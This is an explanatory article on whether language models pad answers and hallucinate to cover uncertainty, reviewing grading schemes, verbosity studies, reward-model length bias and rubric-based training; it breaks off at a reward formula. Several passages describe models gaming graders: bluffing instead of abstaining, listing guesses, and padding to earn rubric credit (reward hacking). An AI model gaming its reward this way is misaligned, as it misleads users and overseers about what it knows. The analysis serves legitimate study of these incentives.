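# Hallucination and Padding: Do Language Models Write Long Answers to Cover the Chance of Being Wrong?

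## What padding, hedging and hallucination are

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fact. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. The models also tend to write more than a question needs, and the surplus text has several names, including padding. One hypothesis is that a model that may be wrong adds candidate answers, details and caveats so that something in its response will count as right.

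Answers are getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that mean output length on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and about fivefold for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps may well be useful, so a word count alone is poor evidence of padding.

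### One question, four answers

Which Dutch player scored a goal in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup? Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, use this question to explain how they grade SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each. The answer is Wout Weghorst. Here are four replies a model might give:

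- "Wout Weghorst."
- "Wout Weghorst, Virgil van Dijk, Memphis Depay."
- "One of the Dutch attackers."
- "Wout Weghorst scored, in the 83rd minute and again in the eleventh minute of stoppage time. The match was a quarter-final at the Lusail Stadium. It finished 2–2, and Argentina won the penalty shoot-out 4–3."

A claim is one checkable statement. The long reply makes seven (the scorer, two times, the round, the stadium, the score, the shoot-out). All are true, but only the scorer's name answers the question. Coverage, or recall, is the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, and strict precision is the share that are both true and needed.

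| Reply | Coverage | Factual precision | Strict precision | SimpleQA grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | correct |
| Three names | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | incorrect |
| Vague | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | not attempted |
| Long | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | correct |

The last column follows from Wei and colleagues' definitions. A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge, so the reply with three names is graded incorrect although it includes Weghorst. The long reply is graded correct. It would still be graded correct if it added that van Dijk scored the first Dutch penalty (the goalkeeper saved it), because that error does not contradict the scorer's name. SimpleQA therefore penalizes lists of guesses but not false details that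 are consistent with the reference answer.

Other scoring rules give the same replies different scores. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) compared long and short answers by recall alone, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. By this measure, the three names get full marks. The "1 of 3" in the table is also debatable, because it assumes that the list means "all of these scored". If the list means "one of these scored", it is a single true statement.

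Abstention means declining to answer, or leaving out a claim, because of doubt. The obvious example is "I don't know", which SimpleQA classifies as "not attempted", along with vague replies.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a model attaches 75% confidence, about 75% should be right, so calibration is the one measure that a single reply can't illustrate. It is usually compared to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast. When Wei and colleagues asked 2024 models for a percentage with each answer, accuracy rose with stated confidence, but the models were consistently overconfident.

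### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It can be very short, and no longer than the correct answer would be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, the lead author of the 2026 study, all wrong. The long football reply, by contrast, is mostly padding but contains no errors. The definitions alone don't link padding to hallucination, so the claim that they are linked needs evidence.

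Researchers disagree about what makes a statement "unsupported". *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts a statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, even when it happens to be true. By that definition, a lucky guess at someone's birthday is a hallucination, though it would count as correct on SimpleQA. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates errors about the world from errors about a source. If an article reports that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine and the summary says they rejected it, the summary is unfaithful to the article, regardless of what the regulators did. The same paper acknowledges that researchers have not settled on one scheme.

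Kalai and colleagues note that responses with several vague claims are hard to classify, and they avoid the problem by labeling each whole response as either valid or an error. This works for short answers such as birthdays but is awkward for long ones, because a reply with one false detail among twenty gets the same label as a reply that is false throughout. Counting errors claim by claim distinguishes these cases.

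### Padding and hedging

Padding is content that a writer could remove without making the answer less useful for the question asked. It may be true, and whether a detail counts as padding depends on the question. The minute of each goal is useful to someone writing a match report but is padding for someone settling a bet on who scored.

Length is a poor measure of padding. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a model that rated other models' answers for verbosity and gave high verbosity scores to anything long. The corrected instructions reserved high scores for repetition, filler, tangents and surplus examples. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) padded real answers with text from answers to unrelated prompts, repeats of the answer's own content, or fresh material from other answers to the same prompt. A score designed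 to track new, relevant information barely moved for the unrelated and repeated text but rose substantially for the fresh material. Padding is harder to judge when the material is fresh. The detail about the Lusail Stadium is true, new and on topic, but the person who asked for a name had no use for it.

Answers can also leave out too much. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, treats withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a kind of lying (OpenAI, 2025). It also calls for straight answers without "excessive qualifications" where no real moral dispute exists. In its example, a bad answer to the question of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports begins by calling the matter complex. A sensible reading is that a caveat is padding if it wouldn't change what the reader believes or does.

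The term "hedging" comes from linguistics. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces it to George Lakoff, who in 1973 described expressions that make a statement more or less fuzzy, and to Bruce Fraser, who described hedges as a way for speakers to signal how committed they are to what they say. Studies of language models often use the term in a similar sense. For example, *Jagged Judges* (2026) rates hedging from 1 to 5 by the amount of counterargument, stated uncertainty and caveats in a response.

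The hypothesis about long answers needs a broader definition of hedging, as any way of lowering the risk that a grader marks the answer wrong. This includes giving caveats, listing several candidate answers, being vague and adding material. Zhang and colleagues collected real examples. When asked what costumes some teenagers have to wear in a story, a model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" (the reference answer was bunny costumes). When asked the size of a dataset, a model replied "It is very large" (the answer was 3029).

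The meaning of a study's figures depends on which sense of hedging it uses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was still a weak warning of error, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. These figures cover only expressed doubt. They do not show that models played safe in only a quarter of their wrong answers, because a model can also play safe by listing several names or choosing a vague phrase, without writing "probably".

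Hedging does not imply a conscious intention in either sense. The broad sense describes how text affects the chance of a bad mark. Training can make such text more common because answers containing it scored better, without any plan or awareness of doubt.

### How models learn to answer, and how graders score them

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which doesn't label statements as true or false. OpenAI notes that spelling follows patterns a model can learn, but an obscure person's birthday doesn't, so a model that continues the sentence fluently will supply a plausible date. In later stages, the model writes answers and a grader scores them. The grader is either a person or another language model, called a judge. Training then makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called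 the reward.

Short questions are usually scored by accuracy, the share answered correctly. OpenAI compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA. One, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if abstaining earns the same zero as a wrong answer, some guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

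This explains bluffing but not yet padding, because a model can bluff about a birthday with a single date. Longer answers score higher only if the grader gives credit for more than one attempt or for content beyond the core answer.

Graders of long answers often give partial credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, yes or no, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. Suppose a rubric for the football question gave five points for the scorer, three for the times of the goals and two for the final score. The answer "Wout Weghorst" would get five out of ten. The long reply would get all ten, and its sentence about the stadium would not lower its score.

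A rubric can also penalise unwanted content, but few criteria do so in practice. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of the criteria in RubricHub, a widely used training collection, in which 90.2% reward the presence of something and 8.6% reward the absence of something.

The main alternative measures factual precision by splitting the answer into claims and checking each one against a reliable source. This catches the invented penalty but doesn't penalize the useless detail about the stadium. Used alone as a reward, factual precision has the opposite weakness from a rubric. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) observes that rewarding only factual grounding teaches a model to avoid unsupported content but gives it no reason to cover more of what the user asked for. The safest policy under this reward is to write very little. Ryu and colleagues therefore combine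 coverage with strict precision in a single reward.

### Three forms of the hypothesis

The weak form of the hypothesis is that longer answers are more likely to contain errors. Some version of this follows almost directly from arithmetic. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, a one-claim answer contains an error 5% of the time and a twenty-claim answer about 64% of the time, even though the model is equally reliable per claim. So it matters whether a study counts errors per answer or per claim. Mahmoud and colleagues find that criteria rewarding the presence of content are associated with longer answers, a higher density of claims, and lower overall quality as rated by judges without a rubric. They describe this evidence as correlational.

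The middle form of the claim is that doubt causes longer answers. Zhang and colleagues hold a view of this kind and call the behaviour verbosity compensation. A test has to separate the model's doubt from the difficulty of the question, because a hard question could cause both the doubt and the extra words.

The strong form is that answers are longer because length protects the score. A good test would be to change how the grader scores answers and see whether their length changes. The strong form could be true without the weak one, because a model could protect its score by padding its answers with safe, well-known truths, which would raise its factual precision. The middle form could also be true without the strong one, because a model might ramble when unsure and gain nothing by it.

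There are three other explanations besides this hypothesis. Graders may reward completeness, which teaches models to include everything, just as much on questions they would get right as on those they would get wrong. Length may itself cause the errors, because a model made to keep writing runs out of reliable knowledge and adds less reliable details. Or longer answers may often be better, in which case graders are right to prefer them.

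## The view that models write more when they are unsure

People who are unsure of an answer often give a long one, hoping that part of it will be right. Zhang and colleagues reported the same pattern in language models in 2024 and named it verbosity compensation. Their study founded the view that uncertainty makes models wordy. Zhang, Das and Zhang published a revised version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, at a workshop in November 2025. Both versions test the same 14 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Mistral). The newest date from mid-2024, so the results describe models that are several generations old.

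### Three tokens or fewer

For the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,359 questions from five datasets, keeping only those whose reference answer had fewer than four words. Qasper's questions are about research papers on language processing, and NarrativeQA's are about whole books and film scripts, which average about 70,000 words. LongBench is a mix of questions that require facts from several passages, and in NQ30 the answer is in the middle of 30 documents. The fifth, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam that Zhang and colleagues turned into open questions by offering the options as hints. In four of the five datasets, the model has a source text to search, so being unsure mostly means failing to find the answer there.

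The researchers told each model to use a single phrase, answer in three words, and not repeat the question or explain. They counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose. A token is normally a word or a piece of one, but the examples suggest that punctuation marks counted too, since "Pig, donkey, rabbit" breaks the limit only because of its commas. This rule is very strict. Most people would not call a four-word answer padded, and the study's "verbose" answers look nothing like the page-long replies that users complain about. An advantage of the strictness is that nothing in the instructions justifies the extra words.

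About a third of all answers broke the limit. Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), broke it least often, in 13.62% of its answers. The 2024 abstract gives GPT-4 a verbosity rate of 50.40%, but in the study's tables that is the rate for GPT-4o on NarrativeQA, its worst dataset. Its average over all five datasets is 29.39%. The printed average for Mistral 7B, 74.19%, can't be right either, because the five rates in the same row average 53.63%.

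### Five kinds of wordy answer

Zhang and colleagues then read verbose answers from six pairings of a model with a dataset and sorted them into five types.

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerating | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
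| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Verbose detail | Which NFL player holds the record for the 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Verbose format | What types of activities occur in …? | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" (with the quotation marks) |

Enumerating best fits the hypothesis that models write long answers to cover the chance of being wrong. A list of three animals has three chances of including the right one, and "rabbit" comes close to "bunny". Ambiguity also lowers the risk of a bad mark, because "very large" is hard to prove false. The other types fit poorly. "Pistacia has more species" is simply a wrong answer in a full sentence, and the sprint time gives a grader one more claim that could be wrong.

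The mix of types varies a lot between models and datasets. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, enumerating made up 47.62% of the sorted answers on Qasper, but repeating the question made up 67.86% on MMLU. For Llama 3 70B on Qasper, the most common type was verbose detail, at 32.87%.

Zhang and colleagues sorted only verbose answers that were not fully correct, which limits what these percentages show about the strong form of the hypothesis, in which length protects the score. If a model listed three candidates and one of them matched the whole reference answer, the list got full recall and was left out of the sample. The only lists in the sample are therefore ones that failed, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a list succeeds.

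### The gap in recall

Verbose answers were worse, even on a measure that favours long answers. On Qasper, concise answers contained 62.76% of the reference words on average and verbose ones 42.42%, a gap of 20.34 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure, recall, because extra words can add matches but never remove any.

| Dataset | Gap in recall, 2024 version | Gap in recall, 2025 version |
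|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 20.34 | 13.48 |
| LongBench | 8.65 | 6.17 |
| NarrativeQA | 9.37 | 4.36 |
| NQ30 | 9.32 | 7.69 |
| MMLU | 12.69 | 10.90 |
| Average | 12.07 | 8.57 |

In the 2024 version, concise answers did better in 63 of the 70 model-dataset pairs. The exceptions include all three Gemini models on NarrativeQA, and Claude 3 Haiku on LongBench, where recall was 9.15 points higher for verbose answers. The 27.61-point gap on Qasper in the 2024 abstract is for Llama 3 70B alone.

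The gaps in the 2025 version are smaller because Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of verbose. They dropped the three-token rule and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify whether each answer contained redundant words. Its labels matched their own on 93 of 100 answers. This more sensible definition reduced the average gap by nearly 30%. The remaining gap may still be somewhat inflated, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the reference answer and could have labeled some answers redundant just because they were wrong. The 2025 version reprints the old verbosity rates unchanged, so those rates presumably still use the three-token rule.

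In a small test reported in the appendix, Zhang and colleagues cut off Llama 3 8B's verbose answers on Qasper after four tokens and scored them again. Recall fell only 1.8 points, from 44.93% to 43.13%, even though recall never penalizes extra words. This counts against the strong form of the view, because the extra words did little to protect the score, at least for this model on this dataset. However, if the graders used in training rewarded longer answers, the model could keep writing them where they no longer help.

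### Doubt and the first word

A lower score for verbose answers shows only that length goes with error. To connect length with doubt, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure of doubt. For three models with public weights they used perplexity, which they could compute from the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each of the $n$ tokens it wrote:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

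Perplexity is 1 if every token is certain and 4 if every token has a probability of one in four. GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights are not public, so its uncertainty was measured by sampling several answers to the same question and computing a score that rises as the answers differ more in meaning. In all four models, uncertainty rose with answer length, increasing sharply at around three tokens.

Perplexity is a questionable measure of uncertainty here. It divides by the number of tokens to make short and long answers comparable, but *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that scores built on token probabilities have a length bias that remains after this kind of correction. Some of the rise could therefore come from the formula. *U-Space* (2026) cites related work in which measures of uncertainty and of correctness share a length bias, which distorts comparisons between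 them. This objection applies less to the GPT-3.5 Turbo result, which compares whole answers. The concise and verbose answers also belong to different questions, so harder questions might explain both the uncertainty and the length.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a mechanism. One question asked for the average length of the sentences in a dataset. The reference answer was 15.5, and Llama 3 8B wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". "Average" had 48% of the probability on the model's five most likely first tokens, a quotation mark had 29%, and "15", the start of the right answer, had 18%. When another question asked how many people had taken part in a satisfaction study, "34" had 98%, and the model correctly wrote "34,432 users".

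On this account, a model that has found the answer starts with it. When no answer stands out, the model starts with a common, safe word such as "Average", which can't stand alone as an answer, so it has to keep writing. Doubt then causes length, as the middle form of the hypothesis requires, but only because the model has started a phrase that takes more words to finish, not because it is protecting a score. The evidence is thin, though, with only six examples from one model. A proper test would force the model to begin with a number and check whether the answer gets shorter.

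### Longer answers, and a remedy

Zhang and colleagues also looked for this pattern in two kinds of response longer than three words. In the first, models wrote out a chain of thought with a limit of fewer than ten tokens per step, and a response counted as verbose if any step went over the limit. The gap in recall between concise and verbose responses was 24.54 points on MMLU and 21.24 on Qasper for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 10.62 and 13.09 for Gemma 2 9B. The second was a set of 500 trip-planning problems, where Llama 3 8B scored 15.18 with concise plans and 3.62 with verbose ones. These tests are weaker than the main one because a response with many steps has more chances to break the limit, and a hard problem may need more steps.

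The prompt's wording made some difference. When Llama 3 8B was told only to be as concise as possible, with no mention of three words, its gap widened from 13.57 to 17.78 points on MMLU and from 4.39 to 9.73 on Qasper.

They also tested whether better models have a smaller gap, after scaling it by each model's overall recall. On LongBench and NarrativeQA, the gap tended to be smaller for models that could read more text at once (correlations of −0.53 and −0.61), but there was no such trend on MMLU and NQ30. Correlations with general ability, as measured by users' votes, were never stronger than −0.34, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 14 models.

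The proposed remedy is a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first. If its answer is too long, the system discards it and asks a stronger model. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, the verbosity rate on Qasper fell from 63.81% to 16.60%. Both abstracts give the second figure as 16.16%, which is the average over all five datasets. Much of the fall comes simply from using a second model, because the final answer is verbose only if both models are verbose on that question. GPT-4o alone was verbose on 31.79% of the Qasper questions, so the rate would fall to about 20% even if the two models' verbosity were unrelated.

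The cascade treats a long answer as a warning sign, but it doesn't make either model less wordy. Length works quite well as a warning sign. When Zhang and colleagues used a similar system to decide which questions to pass from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, choosing the questions with long answers worked better than choosing those whose answers had the highest perplexity.

### What models do when knowledge runs out

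In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) created uncertainty instead of having to measure it. They asked models for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five, and another began a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an invented artist. A model given such a prompt can stop, change the subject, repeat itself or make something up.

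The weaker models mostly repeated themselves and the stronger ones mostly made things up. The clearest comparison comes from Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes that all learned from the same data. For people who do not exist, the share of made-up answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Within a single list the order was nearly always the same: correct items, then false ones, then repeats. (This is also what one would expect if length itself caused the errors.)

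Asking for 25 items can push models to go past what they know, so Ivgi and colleagues repeated the test without the number. The models still went past what they knew. As the Pythia models grew, the average number of repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and the number of false items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Ivgi and colleagues also told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, but nearly all of them produced more false facts than before. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception in the main test. It often ended the list early or changed the subject, although the items it did give were false about as often.

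The Pythia results matter for the strong form because these models had only learned to predict the next word, and no grader had ever scored their answers. They still filled the space with false items when they ran out of true ones, so rewards aren't needed to explain this behaviour. Doubt may not be needed to explain the length of their answers either. Ivgi and colleagues note that models at this stage generally can't write anything shorter than the texts they learned from. A model with this limitation will produce a long list however much it knows, and its knowledge will only affect how much of the list is true.

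### What unsure people do

Zhang and colleagues liken wordy models to hesitant people, but the best-known experiments on hesitant people are about vagueness, not length. Yaniv and Foster argued in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) that anyone giving an estimate trades accuracy against informativeness. A forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80% is nearly certain to be right but too vague to be useful.

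In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) measured how people make this trade-off. They asked 40 students 40 questions with numerical answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. The students answered each question with both a narrow range and a wide one, then picked which of the two they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. Narrow answers were right 32% of the time and wide ones 75%. The students chose the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, and 59% of their chosen answers were right.

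They also chose fairly sensibly. The narrow answer was right half the time when they picked it, and would have been right only 21% of the time when they picked the wide one. In a second experiment that collected confidence ratings, confidence in the narrow answer was the best predictor of the choice. The students were overconfident. On average, they gave their narrow answers a 45% chance of being right, but 28% were.

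People can also choose not to answer. Goldsmith and colleagues summarize experiments from 1996 by Koriat and Goldsmith, who paid participants for each correct answer and fined them for each wrong one. Participants who could skip questions gave fewer answers, and a larger share of those answers were right. When the fine was ten times the payment, they skipped more questions. The strong form needs the same kind of test on language models.

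The comparison holds only partly. Saying "It is very large" is the same move as giving a wide range. People also enumerate possible answers. The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern observe that "Trump or DeSantis" is a safer guess at a party's nominee than "Trump", but less informative. But the wordier types have no counterpart in this research, and being vague takes no extra words. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a study in which witnesses to a filmed robbery gave as many statements after 40 days as they had at first, with the same accuracy of about 90%, but the later statements were less precise.

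Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with very little knowledge often give precise answers they have little confidence in, because an answer vague enough to be safe would be too vague to be useful. This looks more like bluffing than padding. Letting them say "don't know" relieves the conflict between being right and being useful.

### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that test parts of the claim in other ways give good support to the finding that wrong answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple statistics on answer length often match or beat more sophisticated methods of detecting hallucinations. But it explains the link differently from Zhang and colleagues, suggesting that a model that has made one false statement may add text to keep the answer coherent, and that an early error can lead to further ones. In that case, the extra length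 results from the error. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) is closer to Zhang and colleagues' view. It proposes length as a simple measure of uncertainty, on the grounds that a model without an answer will produce longer and emptier text, much as people do in public debates.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well length separates right answers from wrong ones in eight models. Its score is the probability that a signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, length scored between 0.838 and 0.929. Models trained to reason at length averaged 0.872 and the others 0.878, so the signal doesn't depend on that training. But the score fell by 0.079 to 0.220 when a length signal fitted to one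 benchmark was applied to another. Output length in mathematics also includes the working, so it isn't a direct measure of padding.

*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) comes closer to a causal test because it varied the background information given to the model. In thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning, responses were shortest with helpful information and longest with misleading information. Irrelevant information led to much shorter responses than misleading information, so extra reading alone doesn't explain the difference. The misleading information might have made the model less sure, or the model might need more words to rebut a false claim than to accept a true one.

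Other results fit this view less well. *Wrong with Confidence*, which found that most wrong answers express no doubt, also included questions with a missing piece, so that the model had to guess which person or thing was meant. A model covering the chance of being wrong would name the possibilities, or at least say which one it had assumed. Models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context before answering in only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%), although 52.0% of the 471 were wrong. The text search behind this count may have missed some phrasings, but the models still mostly picked one interpretation and answered it.

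Comparing old and new models makes it harder to believe that doubt is the main cause of padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, which measures how much longer answers are than they need to be. The tersest model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, ahead of GPT-5 and other far more capable models. If doubt determined how wordy models are in general, the model with the least knowledge should write the most. Many models also added context, qualifiers and restatements when a short answer was enough. Doubt may still make a given model wordier on some questions than on others, but it doesn't explain why newer models write so much in general. The paper suggests that graders' preference for thorough-looking answers may be part of the reason.

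## The view that graders pay for completeness, so models learn to include everything

Newer models may write long answers simply because graders reward them. If a grader gives points for what an answer contains and takes few away for what it should have left out, training will favour long answers to both easy and hard questions. This is a rival to the explanation that models pad when they are unsure, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

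### When one more claim pays

Suppose a model could add one more claim to its answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is right, $g$ the points a grader gives for a right claim, $\ell$ the points the grader takes off for a wrong one, and $c$ the cost of the extra length. On average the claim gains $pg$ and loses $(1-p)\ell + c$, so adding it pays when

$$pg > (1-p)\ell + c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{\ell + c}{g + \ell}$$

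A grader might give 1 point if the one right answer to a question appears anywhere in the reply. There is no penalty for wrong candidates as such, but a length penalty subtracts 0.05 points for each candidate listed. A candidate is then worth listing if its probability of being right is above 0.05. A fairly sure model that gives its candidates probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 should list only the first, while an unsure model that gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 should list all four.

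| Candidates listed, most likely first | Expected score, sure model | Expected score, unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 4 | (has only three) | 0.80 |

The unsure model more than doubles its expected score by listing everything. This example illustrates the strong form of the hypothesis, since length protects the score and only the unsure model benefits from writing more.

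The result depends heavily on the small deduction for length. Without it, a model includes every candidate that has any chance of being right, so the sure model pads its answer with two more candidates to gain the last 0.05, though its first would be right 95% of the time. If the grader also deducts a full point for each wrong candidate, the probability a candidate needs to be included rises to 0.525. The sure model then still gives one name, and the unsure model gives none. The same doubt can therefore lead to the longest answer or to no answer, depending on the grader.

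Questions that get long answers usually call for several facts, and for these, more doubt can make the answer shorter. Suppose someone asks for the symptoms of iron deficiency, and the grader gives a point for each correct symptom, deducts nothing for wrong ones, and applies the same deduction for length. A model that is 90% sure of each of twelve symptoms should name all twelve. A model that is 90% sure of four, and at most 5% sure of any other, should stop at four, so the better-informed model writes three times as much.

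In practice, $p$ is the chance that the grader gives credit for a claim, which isn't quite the chance that the claim is true. A true claim earns nothing if the grader wasn't looking for it, and a careless grader may give a point for a vague or false one. So even a model with perfect knowledge of a subject could gain by including everything, because it can't predict which facts are on the grader's list. More knowledge of the subject wouldn't remove that uncertainty about the grader.

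### Why guessing beats abstaining

In a well-known special case of the rule, neither wrong answers nor length is penalized, so any answer with a chance of being right is worth giving. This is why a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" in the proof by Kalai and colleagues. Their article in *Nature* follows a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech that makes the same argument.

The 2025 paper also looks at how ten widely used benchmarks score answers. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a "fair" answer containing hallucinations. OpenAI adds that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They set incentives, which matter only if developers train or select models for high scores.

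This argument is about guessing, and applying it to padding extends it. The 2025 paper's examples are mostly questions about a single fact, where a model can bluff by giving one date and gains nothing by writing more. For open-ended requests such as a biography, the paper suggests counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, while noting that the number of errors would naturally matter too. Padding tends to lower the score under that rule, because every extra claim could be false. It helps only if the grader accepts a match anywhere in a list, gives credit for each correct item, or favors long answers.

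### Do graders like long answers?

Many graders reward completeness, though less uniformly than they used to. Singhal and colleagues were among those who documented this preference in reward models and automatic evaluators in 2024. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers to predict which ones people will like, and training uses its predictions as scores. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model can learn that preference.

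People do seem to favour more complete answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, then rated up to four responses per prompt. Length, formatting and other features that the survey never asked about were at least as strongly linked to the ratings as text-based measures of those seven qualities. The median response was only 57 words long, so these ratings are weak evidence about page-long answers.

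In the same data, people whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings would average these preferences.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a strong link between the length of medical answers and the grades they get from language models acting as judges. On one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher and a rank 1.31 places better, comparing answers to the same question graded by the same judge and adjusting for which model wrote them. On a second set, of conversations, longer answers also did better at every conversation length, and at six turns a doubling was associated with a rank 3.00 places better. This doesn't show that the judges were wrong to prefer longer answers,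 because a longer medical answer may contain more of what a patient needs.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to hold quality constant by showing five model judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge should have called a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Claude's score reflects a difference of only six pairs, which is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers. On another 25 pairs, where one answer was cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

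Formatting had a larger effect than length for most of these judges. When only the formatting differed, four of the five strongly preferred headings, bullets and other markdown to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators who saw 30 of these pairs chose the markdown version only 57% of the time. Long answers from chatbots tend to have a lot of formatting, so some of what looks like a preference for length in other studies may be a preference for formatting.

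Reward models have changed too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five on grade-school mathematics, where an answer can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong solution of about 184 words, a right one of about 171, and a wordier version of the right one, averaging 477. An older reward model couldn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones when the lengths were similar, but usually preferred the right solution when it was long. But several newer models were more likely to choose a wrong solution over a right one when the right one was wordy. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and this seems to have overcorrected.

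In the same study, all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding doubt to right answers also reduced the reward models' accuracy in ranking them by 22.6% on average. A model trained on these scores would learn to leave its doubts out, so any hedging it learned would have to take the form of adding candidates or details without saying that it was unsure.

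Breadth may be one way to do that. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with human judgment on several surface features, including vagueness. In one example, most human evaluators chose an answer with specific technical details, while the reward models scored a vague one higher that listed broad, superficial points. The paper calls this a common failure. A list of generalities is hard to mark wrong and touches on many things a grader might be looking for, so it does well under the inclusion rule. The human judgments are weak evidence here, though, because the three expert annotators were the paper's own authors.

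### What happened when a rubric was the reward

These studies measure what graders like, not what a model learns from being graded. Mahmoud and colleagues did the training. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it on medical and science questions, with a separate run for each subject and judge. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, a judge checked each against the question's rubric, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

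$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

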